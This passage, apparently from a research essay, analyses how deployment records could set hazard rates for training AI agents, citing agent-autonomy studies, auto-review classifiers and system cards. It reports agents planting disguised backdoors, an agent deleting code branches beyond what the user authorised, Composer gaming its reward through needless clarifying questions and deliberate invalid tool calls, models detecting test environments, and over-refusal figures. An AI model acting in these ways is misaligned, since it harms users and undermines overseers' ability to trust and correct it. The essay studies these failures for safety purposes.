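A-GEM protects the average over its stored examples, so it could let one type of hazard get worse while the others improve. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting the rate of safety regressions instead of the average safety loss, and reports fewer regressions than standard methods. Such a limit would suit an agent with 50 types of hazard. Checking could require few examples, since *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* found that a single example was enough to locate the safety gradient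 in a chat model. But chat refusals resemble one another far more than overwriting a draft resembles exposing a password, so an agent would probably need at least one example of each type of hazard.

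## What deployment records show about natural hazard rates

A natural-frequency stage requires a figure for how often hazards occur in use. The file agent's 1% is invented. Developers of a real agent would have to estimate the rate, most likely from records of what earlier agents did.

The estimate of the hazard rate doesn't have to be exact. If a lost file is 10 times as bad as an interruption, stopping at a folder that nobody has opened for a year is the better choice only when the hazard rate exceeds about 2.2%. If a lost file is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.2%. Developers who estimate the rate at 0.5% or 2% when it is really 1% would therefore still train the right behaviour at this folder in both cases. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten could train the wrong behaviour.

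### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending an email) made by agents that outside companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude, Anthropic's own model, rated each call in its context. It judged that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human involved in some way.

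Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, but the staff checked Claude's ratings against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. Rating errors matter more for a figure as small as 0.8%. If Claude mislabelled 0.4% of the reversible calls, about half of the calls it labelled irreversible would actually be reversible.

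In the group of calls with the highest average risk, agents planted backdoors for stealing access keys and disguised them as ordinary software features. Anthropic suspects that many calls like these were security evaluations rather than real work. Even a few evaluations can distort a low hazard rate. If 0.1% of all calls came from evaluations and a tenth of those were hazardous, a true rate of one hazardous call in 10,000 would appear twice as high. But Anthropic left out groups of tasks that only a few customers perform, so its list of risky tasks may miss unusual hazards.

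An irreversible action also isn't necessarily a hazard. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer, but most such emails do no harm. Some harmful actions are reversible. A developer can roll back a faulty update to an online shop, but the shop may lose a day's sales first. And when an agent handles a hazard well, the log may contain no irreversible call, for example when the agent finds that a folder holds the only copy of a contract and does not delete it.

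### From single calls to whole sessions

The 0.8% is a rate per call, whereas the file agent's 1% is a rate per episode. If calls were independent, a session of 100 calls would contain at least one irreversible action with probability 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. The table gives the same calculation for sessions of other lengths. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that one irreversible call in 80 is hazardous and that no reversible call is.

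| Calls in the session | At least one irreversible call | At least one hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 55% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 98% | 4.9% |

One set of records can thus yield a "natural rate" of 0.01%, 0.8%, 1% or 55%, depending on the unit and what counts as a hazard. Developers who trained on 100-call episodes and put an irreversible action in 55% of them would match the records. But if they treated all those actions as hazards, they would have built another enriched stage.

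Real calls are not independent, since an agent that sends one meeting reminder will often send several. With 100 calls per session and 0.8% of calls irreversible, sessions average 0.8 irreversible calls. That average would result if 80% of sessions contained one irreversible call each, or if only 10% contained eight each. Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions, so the study can't show what share of sessions contain an irreversible call.

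Sampling by call also gives more weight to long jobs. A programming agent that edits files 300 times is 30 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that finishes in ten calls. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, which may have little in common with the work of an office file agent.

### Why approvals and denials are poor labels

Developers might instead count how often a person or a safety check blocked an action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. A separate reviewing agent checked the other 720 and denied seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in the other three.

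The rate in this snapshot is 7.2%, 0.07% or 0.03%, depending on which event we count. The 7.2% figure depends mainly on where OpenAI drew the boundary of the restricted area. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the ratios vary with the use, the environment and the settings.

Human decisions are no better as labels. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The same users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that many click through the prompts without reading them. In a controlled study, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

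Suppose 1% of real prompts were dangerous and users caught them as rarely as the testers did. Correct refusals would then make up about 0.14% of all prompts. Since users reject 3%, more than nine in ten rejections would be of harmless commands, while the log would record 86% of the dangerous ones as approved. (The testers were not working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful.)

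Counting the actions that automatic checks block can overstate the hazard rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and missed 17% of a small set of dangerous ones. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would block about 40 harmless calls and an average of 0.8 dangerous ones per 10,000. A count of its denials would then overstate the hazard rate by a factor of about 40.

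A standard formula corrects for both kinds of error:

true rate = (share blocked − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

However, the formula works only if developers know the false-alarm rate very precisely. With a sample of 10,000 calls, that rate has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.12 percentage points. The corrected hazard rate then has a margin of ±0.15 points, which is 15 times the rate developers are trying to estimate.

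### Why logs are not a neutral sample

Even perfect labels would not make the logs representative, because the agent, its users and its developers all influence what the logs contain.

**People step in before harm occurs.** Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. When a user halts a deletion, the log doesn't show whether the folder held the only copy of anything. Developers who discard interrupted episodes may therefore lose many hazards. But if they count every interruption as a hazard, they will greatly overcount, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%).

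Confirmed cases are scarce for the same reason. Anthropic collected only 52 real examples of Claude Code going dangerously beyond what a user had authorised. Each was an action attempted in a real session that an employee denied or someone flagged later. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes deleted remote branches of a code project and an attempt to restructure a live database.

**The earlier agent's caution affects how many hazards are counted.** Suppose 1% of office episodes contain a hazard. A file agent that stops at 95% of hazards makes only five destructive mistakes in 10,000 episodes, so developers who count only those mistakes would estimate the hazard rate at 0.05%. If a natural-frequency stage then lowered the share of hazards the agent stops at to 73%, the next log would contain 27 mistakes, and the estimated rate would rise fivefold even though the true rate had not changed.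 If the agent keeps refusing to delete folders, staff will also delete them themselves, and those cases will disappear from the log.

Real failures are still useful for testing. hugobowne, in *Claude Code*, summarises an Anthropic test built from internal sessions in which a model had deleted files, killed jobs without permission or done something similarly destructive. Anthropic cut each session just before the destructive action and ran it again from there. The hazards are realistic, but they include only those that an earlier model mishandled, so the test can't show whether a new version has lost the ability to deal with hazards that the old one avoided.

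**Harm may surface late or never.** An office may discover that a contract is missing only when a dispute arises two years later, and may blame a colleague rather than the agent. Confirmed cases will therefore over-represent fast, visible failures such as a crashed server. Developers who set the natural rate from incident reports would underestimate how often slow failures happen.

**The measured rate also depends on which sessions are examined.** In May and June 2026, Anthropic graded Claude Code sessions that its safety monitoring had already flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the automatic classifier. These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If monitoring flagged one session in 1,000 and missed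 nothing, 6.3% would correspond to about six sessions in 100,000.

**Hazard rates differ between customers.** Suppose the rate is 0.5% in nine offices out of ten and 5.5% in the tenth, which has no backups. The average is 1%, and at that rate an unopened folder has a 4.8% chance of being a hazard. The actual chance is 2.5% in the nine offices and 23% in the tenth. If a lost file is 10 times as bad as an interruption, an agent trained on the average would go on at every unopened folder, even in the tenth office, where it should stop. A better estimate of the average would not help. The agent would have to learn to recognise what kind of office it is in, as the driving agents that Jiang and colleagues trained with SAMPLR learned to recognise icy tracks.

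**Attackers respond to the agent.** Planted instructions, unlike lost contracts, might become more common when an agent becomes careless. If only one malicious email in 1,000 gets past a cautious agent, few people will bother to send them. Once a natural-frequency stage has made the agent less suspicious, more of these emails are likely to succeed, which gives attackers a reason to send more. The attack rate in the old logs would then be lower than the rate the new agent faces. This is an inference from attackers' incentives, and none of these records measures the effect. But it gives developers a reason to leave attacks out of a natural-frequency stage and set the agent's caution towards them separately.

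Trębacz and colleagues note that OpenAI's internal traffic also contains too few of the rare dangerous cases, so they used real traffic to measure how often the reviewing agent approves ordinary actions, and partly synthetic data to test its safety. A developer planning a last training stage could likewise take harmless episodes from the logs and hazards from elsewhere, but would still have to choose the hazard rate.

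### What developers report about overcaution

Deployment records are also weak evidence of how much excess caution there is to remove. Anthropic classified why Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped to get approval or confirmation before an action in 11% of cases, to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35%, and to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21%.

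The 11% is a share of stops, so it doesn't measure how often the agent asks for approval per session. It also doesn't separate necessary requests from needless ones. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, as we would expect if it were responding to real uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

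System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, cover overcaution more directly, though mostly through tests before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that both over-refusals and reckless or destructive actions fell substantially compared with Opus 4.7. Recalibration alone would not normally lower both, so the newer model was probably better at recognising when caution was needed. However, it was more vulnerable to planted instructions in several agent settings before Anthropic applied its other safeguards.

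Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a different pattern. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. A model that had mainly become more willing to act would behave this way. The tests measure how the model responds to users' requests, so they don't show whether it would check a folder before deleting it.

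Some needless stops come from parts of the product other than the agent. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has separate classifiers that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that these classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's did, and that Anthropic considers the two sets equally robust. Training the agent on natural-frequency data would not have removed those blocks, so developers need to find out which component is stopping the work before they retrain anything.

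Developers also move the boundary in the other direction. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after they became less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI was responding to the models' weakness, so the adjustment would have been needed even if the share of dangerous requests had stayed the same.

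The system cards contain little detail about the order of training. The Opus 4.8 card describes a mix of public, private and synthetic data, followed by substantial further training towards the behaviour Anthropic wants, with no mention of a final stage in which hazards are about as frequent as in deployment. According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the summary for the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is essentially unchanged. Descriptions this general would probably omit such a stage even if it existed.

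### Training on live interactions

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has described training its model on real use. This avoids having to estimate a natural rate, because hazards turn up as often as users' work produces them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer:

1. Cursor releases a version of the model to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
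2. It converts users' responses into rewards and updates all of the model's weights.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests to catch any serious decline.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

In a comparison on live users, this training raised the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction by 3.13%. The published measures do not include how often the model avoided serious harm.

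At one point, the training made Composer more hesitant. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and unwanted edits lowered it. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

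The hazard rate was natural by construction, so it can't explain the excess questions, but the reward can. If the file agent received no penalty for asking a question and no reward for finishing a job, its threshold for stopping would be zero, and it would do best to ask about every folder, whether hazards occurred in 30% of episodes or one in a million. A natural-frequency stage with such a reward would increase the overcaution it was supposed to remove.

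Composer had also exploited the way Cursor filtered its data. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples. Developers who drop interrupted or unfinished episodes from a natural-frequency stage could similarly let an agent avoid penalties by leaving difficult jobs incomplete.

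Live feedback can make an agent reckless too. Composer usually receives a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is soon enough to catch an unwanted change but not a missing contract that nobody looks for until the next audit. If the file agent earned a reward whenever a user approved a deletion, and users were no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, it would be rewarded for about 86% of its dangerous deletions and so would mostly learn the wrong lesson from hazards, even though they occurred at their natural rate.

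Simulated training avoids real losses and can give every episode a correct label, but an agent may behave differently in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then tries tricks to earn more reward. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. If the file agent can tell that its practice offices are artificial, it may learn to relax only there and remain as cautious as before in real offices.
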